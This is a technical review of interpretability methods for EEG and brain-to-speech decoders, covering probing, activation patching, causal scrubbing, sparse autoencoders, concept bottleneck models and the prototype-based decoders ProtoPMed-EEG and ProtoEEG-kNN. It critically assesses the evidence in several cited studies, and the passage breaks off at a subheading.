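Researchers usually look for information inside a network by training a probe, a simple model that predicts some quantity from the network's internal activity. Suppose one layer of a seizure detector has two units, and the detector computes its output only from the first. If the second unit varies with the patient's age, a probe will predict age well from this layer, but changing that unit would not change any output. The probe shows that the layer contains information about age, but testing whether the detector uses that information requires an intervention, such as changing the second unit.

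EEG foundation models show the same gap. In *Probing Spatial and Spectral Grounding in EEG Foundation Models*, Avramidis, Tashev and Emmanouilidou (2026) trained a linear classifier on the internal activity of several models to distinguish four imagined movements. They then scrambled the codes that represent each electrode's position without changing the EEG.

| Model | Change in internal activity, relative to its size | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
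|---|---|---|---|
| REVE | 71% | 45.5% | 34.0% |
| CSBrain | 89% | 44.0% | 33.7% |
| LaBraM | 81% | 35.4% | 34.3% |

LaBraM's activity changed more than REVE's, but its accuracy hardly fell. LaBraM had less accuracy to lose because it started closer to the 25% expected from guessing. Even so, it lost only about a tenth of its advantage over guessing, while REVE lost more than half.

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) makes the comparison on a larger scale, with 945 combinations of 63 standard EEG features, three models and five clinical tasks. Probes found the feature in 847 combinations (89.6%). The study then erased from the model's internal activity the directions that vary with the feature, and ran the rest of the network on what remained. In 648 combinations (68.6% of the 945), performance fell reliably and by more than it did after a random erasure.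 In the other 199 of the 847, the model contained the feature, but there was no reliable evidence that the model used it.

The 68.6% may be too high because many EEG features rise and fall together, so erasing one also removes part of others. For LaBraM on seizure detection, all 63 features counted as used, which suggests that the test could not separate them. The random erasures also did not always remove as many directions as the real ones. On the other hand, both the probes and the erasures were linear, so they would miss features that a model stores nonlinearly.

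### Activation patching in a speech decoder

Interventions can test two different claims about part of a network:

- Its activity is sufficient for an output if inserting it produces that output even when the other activity comes from a different recording.
- Its activity is necessary if replacing it destroys the output even when everything else stays the same.

If two groups of units both carry the same phoneme, either may be sufficient and neither necessary.

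Activation patching can test both claims. Researchers run the decoder on a source recording and save its internal activity. They then run it on a target recording, overwrite the chosen units with the saved values, and let the remaining layers compute the output.

Maghsoudi and Mishra applied this method to a speech decoder in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (February 2026), then published a second study with Dutta, *Mechanistic Interpretability Reveals Shared Causal Subspaces in Brain-to-Speech Decoders* (September 2026). Both studies used depth-electrode recordings from one participant, who said each of 100 Mandarin sentences aloud twice, mimed it twice by moving the mouth silently, and imagined saying it twice.

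In the decoder, an early convolutional layer with 64 units picks out short-term features of the signal. A recurrent network with 512 output units then combines these features over longer periods. A final linear layer predicts a mel-spectrogram, which shows how much energy the speech has in each of 80 frequency bands over time. Another program turns the spectrogram into sound.

Because the same sentence exists in all three forms, researchers can insert activity from the spoken version while the decoder processes the mimed one. For a set of units S, they measure

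ΔPCC(S) = PCC(ŷ_S, y) − PCC(ŷ_base, y)

Here y is the correct spectrogram, ŷ_base is the decoder's normal prediction, ŷ_S is its prediction after patching, and PCC is the Pearson correlation. If patching raised the correlation from 0.60 to 0.63, ΔPCC would be +0.03.

In the September study, Maghsoudi and colleagues first patched one unit at a time. No single unit made much difference, with average effects around 0.0001 in both layers and for every pairing of speech forms. They then ranked the units by average effect and patched the highest-ranked ones together. With mimed or imagined speech as the target, the correlation improved at first and then fell as they added more units. Spoken recordings were the most useful source. Patching brought no improvement when the target was spoken.

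To find out whether different sources relied on the same units, they identified the most helpful unit for each recording and ranked units by how often they came first. They compared the top k units for two sources with the Jaccard index:

J(k) = number of units in both lists ÷ number of units in at least one list

In the early layer, the overlap was no higher than chance. In the later layer, it settled at around 0.3 to 0.4, roughly five to eight times chance. For example, two random lists of 50 units out of 512 share about five units, which gives an overlap index of about 0.05. With mimed speech as the target, the overlap reached about 0.8 for the shortest lists.

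The units still varied a good deal between sentences. Even in the most consistent case, patching spoken activity into mimed speech at the later layer, 69 different units came first at least once across 200 recordings, and the five most frequent came first in 35% of them.

### What the patching results prove

The February study also replaced the activity of a whole layer. Its most striking results come from this experiment:

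| Recording given to the decoder | Activity inserted | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken | none | 0.752 |
| Imagined | none | 0.725 |
| Mimed | none | 0.569 |
| Imagined | whole layer from spoken | 0.954 |
| Mimed | whole layer from spoken | 0.954 |
| Spoken | whole layer from imagined | 0.177 |

Maghsoudi and Mishra conclude that internal activity from spoken recordings is sufficient for good decoding of imagined speech, and necessary for decoding spoken speech well. But in this decoder, the recording can affect the output only through the layer they replaced. Their own formula for the patched output makes this clear:

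ỹ = f_after(z_spoken)

Here z_spoken is the layer's activity for the spoken recording, and f_after stands for all later layers. The imagined recording does not appear in the formula, so the decoder has decoded the spoken one. That would explain why the imagined and mimed rows have exactly the same score. Replacing the imagined recording with random noise should also give 0.954.

The figure of 0.954 is puzzling because spoken recordings scored only 0.752 without patching. In another experiment, Maghsoudi and Mishra overwrote a quarter of the early layer with imagined activity, and the spoken recordings still scored between 0.93 and 0.94. The patching experiments may therefore have used easier conditions than the baseline, such as recordings from the training data, although the paper does not mention this. The patched scores can't yet be safely compared with the unpatched ones.

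The September experiments are more informative because most units keep their activity from the target recording. However, the source is still a recording of the same sentence, and often a clearer one. Imagined speech makes no sound, so the correct spectrogram presumably comes from the spoken version, and the spoken recording may also match the spectrogram's timing better. A useful control would insert activity from a different spoken sentence. If the output improved just as much, the units would carry general features of speaking aloud, such as rhythm, rather than the content of the sentence.

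#### Ranking and testing on the same recordings

Maghsoudi and colleagues did all their patching on recordings held out from the decoder's training. They don't mention splitting these recordings further, so they seem to have used the same recordings to rank the units and to evaluate the best groups, which would favour the groups they selected. If 512 units had no real effect and differed only by chance, the best of them would still score about three standard deviations above the average and appear helpful. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026), which examines a small language model, therefore recommends matched controls on data that played no part in the selection.

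The ranking also affects the shape of the curve. Suppose four units have effects of +3, +1, −1 and −3, and the effects are additive. Patching them in this order gives running totals of 3, 4, 3 and 0, so the curve rises and falls even though the units don't interfere with one another.

Maghsoudi and colleagues interpret the fall as interference. Their case is stronger for spoken activity patched into mimed speech at the later layer, where 94% of the units had positive effects on their own. If these effects simply added up, the peak would come near the end of the ranking. But the later layer generally peaked with fewer units than the early layer, which has only 64 in total.

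Another weakness of the overlap result is that its chance level assumes every unit is equally likely to appear in a list. But units in the later layer feed directly into the final linear layer, and those with large weights there can change the spectrogram more than others, whatever the source. These units could appear in both lists without carrying anything specific that the speech forms share. A comparison with units of similar output weight would be fairer.

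#### How the two papers word their claims

In the February paper, Maghsoudi and Mishra conclude that the three forms of speech lie on a "shared continuous causal manifold", roughly a smooth range of internal states. Their evidence is that decoding quality changed gradually when they blended the activity of two forms in steps. But small changes in a network's activity usually produce small changes in its output, so a gradual blend would often give this result even for two unrelated recordings.

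The February paper also attributes the performance gap mainly to how the decoder organises information, rather than to signal quality. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because the inserted activity came from a different recording. The September paper suggests that spoken recordings may help more because participants hear their own voices, which adds acoustic information to the neural signal. This explanation conflicts with the February paper's conclusion because it relies on a difference in the signal.

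The September paper's claims are more cautious overall. They concern small groups of units, and the paper lists its reliance on one participant and one network design as a limitation. But its title refers to "shared causal subspaces", and so far the paper has shown only an overlap between two ranked lists.

### Causal scrubbing

Chan and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 as a test of what a component represents. The researcher states a hypothesis, then replaces the component's activity with its activity on other inputs that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) gives the example of a unit that supposedly detects even numbers. If it does, its activity for one even number should be interchangeable with its activity for any other.

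The score compares the network's average error before and after these replacements. According to *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025), a large increase in error means the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete.

One hypothesis might be that a group of units in a speech decoder represents only whether the lips are closed. A researcher could replace those units' activity during an attempted P with their activity during an attempted B or M, since the lips close for all three. If the phoneme error rate stayed at 20%, the hypothesis would pass the test. If it rose to 35%, the units would probably also carry information that separates P from B and M.

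Passing a test such as causal scrubbing is weaker evidence than failing it. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that causal scrubbing can misidentify correlated features. For instance, if the voice always became quieter when the lips closed, a unit that tracked loudness could be mistaken for one that tracked the lips. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes causal scrubbing as the most permissive of the three related tests it compares.

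Maghsoudi and Mishra used a version of this test that locates information without specifying what it represents. They kept 16 of the 64 early channels from a spoken recording of the correct sentence and filled the rest from another spoken recording chosen at random. The correlation was 0.666, compared with 0.564 when they kept a random block of 16 channels. Keeping a selected quarter of the recurrent activity gave 0.462, compared with 0.398 for a random quarter.

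These differences suggest that the selected channels and time window carry more information about the sentence than average. The differences don't show transfer between speech forms, because all the activity in the patched layer came from spoken recordings and the imagined recording again had no influence. When imagined recordings were the source, the selected channels did no better than random ones (both scored 0.575). That score is also far above the 0.177 for a complete set of matching imagined activity, which is hard to explain if the procedure worked as described.

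### Several accounts of one network

Even a perfect test result may not single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute XOR in more than one way. It could detect that at least one input is 1 and rule out the case where both are, or it could detect "first but not second" and "second but not first" separately.

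The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so Méloux and colleagues could examine every possible part of it. They found 85 subnetworks that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each had about 536 consistent ways to label its units with logical operations.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms. For each, they looked for units that responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm's intermediate steps would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Two researchers could therefore prove, by this standard, that the same network uses different algorithms.

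The problem grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of explanations based on subnetworks rose from 38 to 910,000. In the last few layers of a larger network that recognised handwritten digits, they found 3,209 valid subnetworks.

These are toy networks, and XOR has only four basic inputs, so few tests could expose a wrong account. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logical functions at once, the number of accounts fell, at least up to four functions. A speech decoder that handles thousands of sentences might also allow fewer accounts. The researchers accept that larger models may differ, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear has to show why.

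They also point out that an explanation can be useful without being the only valid one, as long as it predicts or helps to control what the network does. For oversight, this is enough only while the competing explanations lead to the same predictions for the patient being assessed. In the earlier Parkinson's example, the brain activity and the noise from the trembling arm might always occur together in the test recordings, so an explanation based on either could pass. The two explanations would lead to different predictions for a patient without tremor, so developers should test the classifier on such patients.

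In their September paper, Maghsoudi and colleagues cite Méloux and colleagues when defining a causal subspace, but they do not report whether other groups of units would improve the output as much as the ones they selected.

### Changing one phoneme or concept

A readable stage lets researchers make an exact prediction before they intervene. In the earlier example, at λ = 0.5, "please pass the bees" scores −13.0 and beats "please pass the peas", which scores −13.5. If the decoder chooses by this score, raising the neural evidence for "peas" by 0.4 should leave the output unchanged, because the "peas" sentence would still score only −13.1, while raising it by 0.6 should switch the output to "peas", because that sentence would then score −12.9.

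Researchers can test the phoneme explanation by raising the probability of P. As a control, they should raise the probability of an unrelated phoneme by the same amount. If "peas" appeared after each change, the decoder would be sensitive to disturbance in general, and the result would not support the explanation.

In a simple two-stage decoder, the search uses only the phoneme probabilities and the language model, so the prediction should hold unless the software contains an error. The test is more useful where information can bypass the readable stage, as the word embeddings do in Brain2Qwerty v2. A developer could keep the embeddings for one sentence and replace the characters with those from another:

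- If the output follows the new characters, they affect the sentence and are a useful part of the explanation.
- If the output hardly changes, the language model relied mainly on the embeddings, and the displayed characters are a poor guide to why it chose those words.
- If the output becomes a mixture, the characters explain part of it.

The same approach works for a named concept, such as "epileptic spike" in a seizure detector. Developers can change the concept's value and check whether the seizure probability moves in the predicted direction.

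If a model has no named concept inside it, researchers can add the pattern to the recording instead. Avramidis and colleagues inserted artificial seizure patterns into EEG recorded while people were not having a seizure. As a control, they inserted noise of the same power. The table gives the average change in the predicted probability of a seizure.

| Model | Rhythmic seizure pattern | Spike-and-wave pattern | Noise |
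|---|---|---|---|
| REVE | +0.113 | +0.097 | −0.053 |
| LaBraM | +0.131 | +0.055 | +0.115 |

Without the noise control, both models would appear to recognise seizure patterns. LaBraM responded more strongly to noise than to the average of the two patterns, so its response was not specific to seizures. REVE's response fits the explanation much better, although the held-out recordings came from only four people.

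### Sparse autoencoders and named features

Researchers have recently begun to look for readable concepts inside EEG models that were not designed to have any. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can name. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues (2026) extracted such features from the models SleepFM, REVE and LaBraM.

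A feature's name needs testing, and the size of the intervention can distort the test. In *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, Cao, Li and Zhu (2026) compared removing the alpha band (8–12 Hz) from EEG recordings with removing an equally wide band at 30–34 Hz. Across 27 combinations of model, dataset and layer, removing alpha changed the features' activity 7.33 times as much on average, which might suggest that many features represent alpha waves.

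But EEG is much stronger at low frequencies, so removing alpha also distorted the recording about three to eight times as much, depending on the dataset. When Cao and colleagues weakened the larger intervention until both interventions distorted the signal equally, the average ratio fell to 1.42, and the ratio was above 1 in 19 of the 27 combinations. The result also depends on how they measure the size of an intervention. Dividing the original responses by the amount of spectral energy removed gave an average ratio of 0.28, which would suggest that the features were more sensitive to the other band.

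Cao and colleagues then checked the features that had seemed most responsive to alpha in unaltered recordings. On average, these features had a slightly negative correlation with alpha power (−0.073), so "alpha detector" would have been a misleading name for them as a group. Their average absolute correlation was 0.143, somewhat higher than the 0.101 for control features. Some features may respond to a lack of alpha, or to something that varies with alpha.

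The study did not test whether the features affect a decoder's predictions, which is easier to do when the autoencoder is built into the decoder. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) builds one into POYO+, which predicts running speed and pupil position from optical recordings of neural activity. All the information passes through the sparse features before the final prediction, so researchers could switch off a feature they had named "running" and check whether the predicted speed changes while the predicted pupil position stays the same.

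## Decoders that decide through named concepts or similar past recordings

Names given to features after training are easy to get wrong, as Cao and colleagues found with their supposed alpha detectors. Developers can instead choose named concepts first and train a decoder to compute its output from them. Another design compares each new recording with labelled recordings from other patients, as a neurologist might compare an unclear EEG with examples in an atlas.

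### From signal to concepts, and from concepts to output

A concept bottleneck consists of two functions:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The function g turns the recording x into a short list of concept scores, and f computes the output ŷ from that list alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) on knee X-rays, with concepts such as "bone spurs", and on photographs of birds. Training requires human labels for both the concepts and the output, but the trained model estimates the concepts itself.

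Suppose a seizure detector for scalp EEG scores three concepts. Its output stage multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results and subtracts 3.

| Concept | Weight in f | Score from g | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythmic discharges | +3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Rhythm speeds up, slows down or spreads | +2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chewing or other muscle activity | −4 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Total (after subtracting 3) | | 0.9 | −2.7 |
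| Probability of a seizure | | 71% | 6% |

The last row converts the total t into a probability with the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ). The detector first labels the recording "seizure". A clinician then sees on the bedside video that the patient was chewing and sets the third concept to 1. The label changes to "no seizure", and the clinician can see that the correction to the third concept caused the change.

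Koh and colleagues stress that such a correction changes a value in the model but nothing in the patient. It shows how the detector would respond to a different concept score, but not what caused the rhythm. The correction would have no effect on the detector's decision if the concepts were only a side output, like the phoneme scores in BIT's end-to-end decoder.

The readable stage doesn't have to reduce accuracy much. On the X-rays, the best concept bottlenecks predicted the severity of arthritis slightly better than a standard network. On the birds, the best one misidentified the species 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for the standard network.

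### Leakage through the concept scores

Koh and colleagues trained their models in three ways:

- Independent training teaches f from the concept labels that people supplied.
- Sequential training teaches g first, and then teaches f from the scores that g produces.
- Joint training teaches both functions at once, so errors in the final output also change the concept scores.

Joint training gave the lowest error on the birds, but it also encourages g to put extra information into the scores, a problem called leakage. Suppose a seizure detector has a single concept, "epileptic spike", and clinicians take any score above 0.5 to mean that a spike is present. The network might learn to give spikes a score of 0.9 in recordings from intensive care, where seizures are common, and 0.7 in recordings from the outpatient clinic. If f then reports a seizure whenever the score exceeds 0.8, its decision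 depends on where the recording was made, but clinicians see only "spike present" in both cases.

Corrections then stop working as expected. A clinician might confirm that an outpatient recording contains a spike by raising the spike score from 0.7 to 1. This would change the label to "seizure", even though the clinician agreed with the model about the spike.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found evidence of leakage in the knee X-ray models. They trained each model with only one of the ten concepts and compared it with a model that received the true value of that concept. The table gives the root mean square error in the severity grade, so lower is better.

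| Training | One concept (range across the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

A jointly trained model with one concept did almost as well as one with all ten, and much better than the model given the true value of its concept. Its single score must therefore have contained information about the severity of arthritis that the concept's name did not cover. The other two training methods gave results close to those for the true values. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only one of the three that works as intended. On the X-rays, it would have raised the error with all ten concepts only slightly, from 0.42 to 0.44.

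Developers of EEG decoders could run the same comparison with concept labels from neurologists, but it can reveal leakage only when the concepts leave out something important. With all ten X-ray concepts, the true values gave a far lower error than any trained model, so a model could have leaked information without beating them, and the leak could have gone unnoticed.

Independent training doesn't guarantee that g recognises a concept from the right part of the input. In the bird models, attribution maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird under both joint and independent training. Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that the maps themselves may be unreliable. Another possible reason is that Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same attribute labels, so a network could recognise the species and infer the wing pattern from that. An EEG model could learn the same shortcut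 if its developers derived the concept labels from each patient's diagnosis.

#### Minimal concept bottlenecks

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. Ordinary training requires each score to contain everything about its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing other information too. In principle, a score could encode the entire recording and still satisfy the objective.

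Their remedy adds a penalty for any information about the input x that remains in a score z once the true concept c is known. In the notation of information theory, training minimises

I(z; x | c)

For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the score towards +3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent. In the earlier example, spikes from intensive care and from the outpatient clinic would both have to score about +3, so the score could not also encode the ward. The setting γ controls the strength of the penalty.

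To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues chose factors that mattered for the task but were missing from the concept list. They calculated how much of the uncertainty about these factors the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts explained. The table compares an ordinary concept bottleneck with one that uses the strongest penalty.

| Image dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strong penalty | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, strong penalty |
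|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects in varying positions) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (simple shapes in a room) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

On the two artificial datasets, the penalty removed the leak completely but also removed most of the accuracy. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this is no loss, because the ordinary model had relied on information that its concepts did not describe. That is a fair judgment of the explanation, but a clinician would still need a better list of concepts before using such a model. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the penalty hardly reduced the measured leak. EEG is at least as variable as photographs, so developers should measure the leak in their own decoder instead of assuming that the penalty has removed it.

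A simpler remedy is to round every score to yes or no before passing it to f. Models built on this idea lost about as much accuracy on MPI3D, which suggests that rounding also stops most of the extra information from reaching the output. Rounding would also discard the network's uncertainty, so a doubtful spike and an obvious one would count the same.

The penalty also made corrections more useful. In ordinary concept bottlenecks, correcting several concepts sometimes increased the number of wrong labels. With a weak or moderate penalty, corrections generally reduced errors more than in the competing designs.

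### Testing a trained EEG model for a named concept

Developers who already have a trained model can look for a concept in it with a concept activation vector, a method that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018. For a seizure detector and the concept "eyes closed", the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect some recordings with the eyes closed and some comparison recordings.
2. Run all of them through the detector and save the activity of one layer.
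3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The concept activation vector v is the direction in which this classifier's score for "eyes closed" rises fastest.
4. Take other recordings, such as those of seizures, and calculate how the detector's seizure score would change if the layer's activity moved slightly in the direction v.

The last step uses the gradient of the seizure score h with respect to the layer's activity a:

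S = ∇h(a) · v

In a layer with two units, the gradient might be (0.5, −0.2) and the vector (0.8, 0.6). Then S = 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28, so moving towards "eyes closed" would raise the seizure score. If S is positive for 90 of 100 seizure recordings, the concept scores 0.9. Researchers compare this score with the scores of vectors from randomly chosen groups of recordings, since a meaningless direction can also score high.

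In *Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model* (2023), Madsen and colleagues applied the method to BENDR, a large network pre-trained on EEG. They took some concepts from already labelled EEG datasets and others from anatomy, such as activity in a particular part of the brain. The anatomical approach is useful because nobody has to label recordings by hand for each concept.

A concept activation vector gives stronger evidence than a probe, because it measures an effect on the output, but weaker evidence than a correction in a concept bottleneck. People often become drowsy when they close their eyes, so a vector for "eyes closed" may partly point towards drowsiness. The final score also counts only how often S is positive, so a large effect and a negligible one can both produce 0.9.

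A negative result is also hard to interpret. When Koh and colleagues used linear classifiers to recover bird attributes from a standard network, the classifiers got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, compared with about 3% for the concept bottlenecks. The standard network may have lacked these attributes, or it may have stored them nonlinearly, which a linear probe can miss.

### How ProtoPMed-EEG compares a recording with 45 prototypes

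Prototype decoders replace the list of concepts with a set of labelled recordings. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (Barnett, Guo and colleagues, 2022) describes ProtoPMed-EEG, which sorts EEG from intensive care into six classes: "seizure", four patterns that can resemble seizures, and "other". The four patterns are sharp discharges that repeat at regular intervals and slow rhythmic waves, each either on one side of the head or on both.

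The decoder makes a prediction in four steps.

1. It divides 50 seconds of EEG into five 10-second pieces. A neural network turns each piece into 255 numbers, and together these form an embedding of 1,275 numbers.
2. It compares the embedding with those of 45 prototypes. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings multiplied by 64, so it is 64 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
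3. It multiplies each similarity by a weight that connects the prototype to a class, and adds up the results for that class.
4. It converts the six class scores into probabilities.

Every prototype is a real recording that at least 20 experts had labelled. Each class has five prototypes, and each of the 15 pairs of classes has one for recordings that fall between the two. Barnett and colleagues, who think of the patterns as a continuum, introduced these mixed prototypes.

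The screen displays three prototypes next to the new recording, with their waveforms and the experts' votes. Under each one are its similarity (SIM), its connection to the predicted class (AFF) and the product of the two (SCORE). An invented case might look like this, with connections at the values of +1 and −1 from which training starts:

| Prototype | SIM | AFF to "seizure" | SCORE |
|---|---|---|---|
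| Seizure | 48 | +1 | +48 |
| Between seizure and generalised discharges | 32 | +1 | +32 |
| One-sided discharges | 16 | −1 | −16 |

These three prototypes add 64 points to "seizure", but the decoder uses all 45. Suppose each of the other 42 has a similarity of only 3.2. Eight of them have a positive connection to "seizure" and 34 a negative one, so together they subtract about 83 points, more than the first three added. The other classes may lose similar amounts, which would leave the ranking the same, but a clinician can't check this from the screen.

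Barnett and colleagues say that their explanations have "perfect fidelity" to the underlying computation. This is true of the complete sum but only partly true of the three prototypes that the interface shows. It is not true of another explanation in the interface, a map that places the new recording among earlier ones. The map reduces 1,275 dimensions to two, so recordings that look close together on it may be far apart in the space where the decoder measures similarity.

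#### Accuracy and the quality of the neighbours

ProtoPMed-EEG did slightly better than SPaRCNet, the conventional network whose first layers it uses, with an average AUROC across classes of 0.91 versus 0.89. The AUROC for a class is the probability that a randomly chosen recording from that class receives a higher score for it than a randomly chosen recording from outside it. On recordings from a second hospital, ProtoPMed-EEG's average dropped to 0.85.

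ProtoPMed-EEG's advantage over SPaRCNet is less certain than Barnett and colleagues suggest. One patient can contribute many similar recordings, so they repeated the comparison with random samples of whole patients. ProtoPMed-EEG had the higher average AUROC in 77% of these samples. They describe the result as statistically significant, but chance could easily produce such a difference.

The value of an explanation by example also depends on whether recordings close together in the embedding belong to the same class. Barnett and colleagues looked up the ten nearest neighbours of each test recording. On average, 71% had the same label as the test recording, compared with 65% for SPaRCNet. For seizures, the share was only 31%. Seizures were rare in the test data, which makes matching neighbours harder to find, but a misleading comparison could also do the most harm for this class. In Barnett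 and colleagues' reader study, non-experts classified more recordings correctly with the system's help, but the study did not isolate the effect of the prototypes.

### ProtoEEG-kNN and epileptiform discharges

A later family of decoders from overlapping research teams looks for interictal epileptiform discharges, brief abnormal waves between seizures that help doctors diagnose epilepsy. Experts often disagree about them. The first decoder, *ProtoEEGNet* (Tang, Willard and colleagues, 2023), compared a new EEG with learned prototypes. ProtoEEG-kNN, introduced in *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (Tang, Donnelly and colleagues, 2025), replaced the prototypes with the entire training set. It compares one second of EEG with 12,411 stored examples and finds the ten most similar.

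The prediction is simply the average label of those ten. Eight specialists had labelled every example, and the label is the share who saw a discharge. If all eight saw one in four of the neighbours, six of eight saw one in another four, and two of eight saw one in the last two, the prediction is

(4 × 1 + 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.75

The average uses no connection weights or hidden terms, so a screen could display everything that goes into it. None of the neighbours comes from the patient being examined, because the team kept each patient's recordings in a single part of the dataset.

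ProtoEEG-kNN also calculates similarity differently. It compares the recordings one channel at a time and then forms a weighted sum:

similarity = Σ over channels (channel weight × channel similarity)

Each channel similarity combines four comparisons. One uses numbers from a neural network, and the other three use the signal's range, variance and frequency content, which a neurologist can understand. To find a channel's weight, the decoder sets all the other channels to zero and runs SpikeNet, an existing discharge detector, on the result. A channel that looks abnormal on its own receives a high weight. This method has the same problem with flat lines that Širca and colleagues found, since a recording with 36 of its 37 channels set to zero is unlike a normal EEG.

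| | Accuracy | AUROC | Experts' first choice as best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpikeNet | 77.1% | 0.844 | not tested |
| Learned prototypes (EEG-ProtoPNet) | 80.2% | 0.866 | 5.2% |
| Nearest neighbours from an earlier method (Deep kNN) | 77.2% | 0.805 | 37.0% |
| ProtoEEG-kNN | 81.2% | 0.876 | 47.4% |
| ProtoEEG-kNN without named features and channel weights | 81.1% | 0.885 | not tested |
| Random EEG with the same label | not applicable | not applicable | 10.4% |

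For the last column, four neurologists and one EEG fellow each looked at 100 recordings with clear discharges. For each recording, they ranked four candidate matches by similarity without knowing which method had chosen them. They ranked ProtoEEG-kNN's match first most often.

The learned prototypes did worse than a random EEG with the same label, although the decoder that used them was 80.2% accurate. So a decoder can classify recordings well by comparing them with examples that experts don't find similar. ProtoPMed-EEG also uses learned prototypes, but for different patterns and with longer recordings, so its matches need their own test.

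Removing the named features and channel weights hardly changed accuracy. Tang and colleagues say they produce much closer matches, and give an example. But the experts did not rank matches from the version without them, so the study doesn't show whether the improvement came from these additions or from searching the whole training set. It also didn't include ambiguous recordings, for which clinicians would most want a good comparison.

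The conference published the paper by Tang and colleagues with its peer reviews, which contain further objections. All the results come from one dataset and one split into training and test recordings. A reviewer also noted that the team used the test set, which researchers should keep for the final evaluation, to compare versions of the decoder with parts removed. Tang and colleagues call for validation on other groups of patients.

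### What the similarity score leaves unexplained

In both systems, the step from similarities to the output is faithful by construction. Anyone with the similarities and labels can repeat the arithmetic and get the same answer. But a neural network computes the similarities from the recordings, and the examples on the screen don't explain how. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A clinician still has to guess how much the decoder's similarity depends on features such as the height of the waves or the time between them.

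The guess can be wrong even when the match looks excellent. Suppose a new recording and its nearest neighbour both contain a sharp wave, and both come from an old amplifier that adds a faint hum. The clinician sees the sharp waves and assumes they explain the match. But the network may have responded to the hum, in which case it would also match a harmless recording from the same amplifier with recordings of discharges. The experts' rankings can't rule this out, because they measure only whether a match is plausible.

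A developer could test this guess by recalculating the similarity with the hum filtered out, then with the hum restored and the sharp wave removed. If only the first change lowers the similarity, the match depended on the amplifier hum. The result would apply only to that pair, so the developer would have to repeat the test on many pairs.

ProtoEEG-kNN could make part of this visible without extra experiments, because its similarity score is a sum of four terms. If the interface displayed them separately, a clinician could see whether a match came from frequency content or from the network's unnamed features. Tang and colleagues don't report how much weight the trained decoder gives each term, although one reviewer asked for these values, so readers can't tell how much of the similarity comes from terms they can interpret.

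### Matching brain activity to a written description

A prototype decoder can store sentences instead of recordings as its examples. *Teaching Neural Decoders with Language* (Wen, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method, Language as Supervision (LaS), which gives each class a short description, such as "The participant is speaking the word: you". A pretrained text model, kept fixed during training, turns each description into 768 numbers. Two learned steps then convert the description's numbers and the brain recording into lists of equal length. The decoder chooses the class whose description has the highest cosine similarity with the recording.

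Wen and colleagues compared this with ordinary training on class labels. In the speech task, 12 people with depth electrodes read 61 Chinese words aloud, and the descriptions used English translations.

| Network | Class labels | LaS | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet | 7.13% | 15.46% | 8.33 |
| CNN-BiGRU | 36.33% | 53.47% | 17.15 |
| EEG-Conformer | 47.34% | 53.56% | 6.21 |
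| Du-IN | 55.27% | 60.49% | 5.22 |

The largest gain was 17.15 points, but the most accurate network gained 5.22. The effect was small in the other tasks, ranging from +0.28 to +1.82 points for imagined finger movements and from −1.76 to +2.48 points for recognising which flickering target a person was watching.

Part of the largest gain, for CNN-BiGRU, could also come from a difference other than the use of language. The model processes each recording forwards and backwards. The version trained on class labels takes its features from the last moment of the recording, where the backward pass has only just begun. The LaS version uses the final result of both passes, so it receives more information.

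There is a second difference for CNN-BiGRU, EEG-Conformer and Du-IN. Their versions trained on class labels squeeze every word's score into the range from 0 to 1 before the training procedure converts the scores into probabilities. Even with perfect scores, 1 for the correct word and 0 for the other 60, the correct word would get a probability of only

e / (e + 60) ≈ 4.3%

Training therefore penalizes even a perfect answer as if it were a poor one. Wen and colleagues took the limit from the published Du-IN code, so they did not weaken the baseline themselves, but a version without the limit would be a fairer comparison. EEGNet doesn't have this problem, though its two versions differ in another training setting.

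#### A reason or only a label

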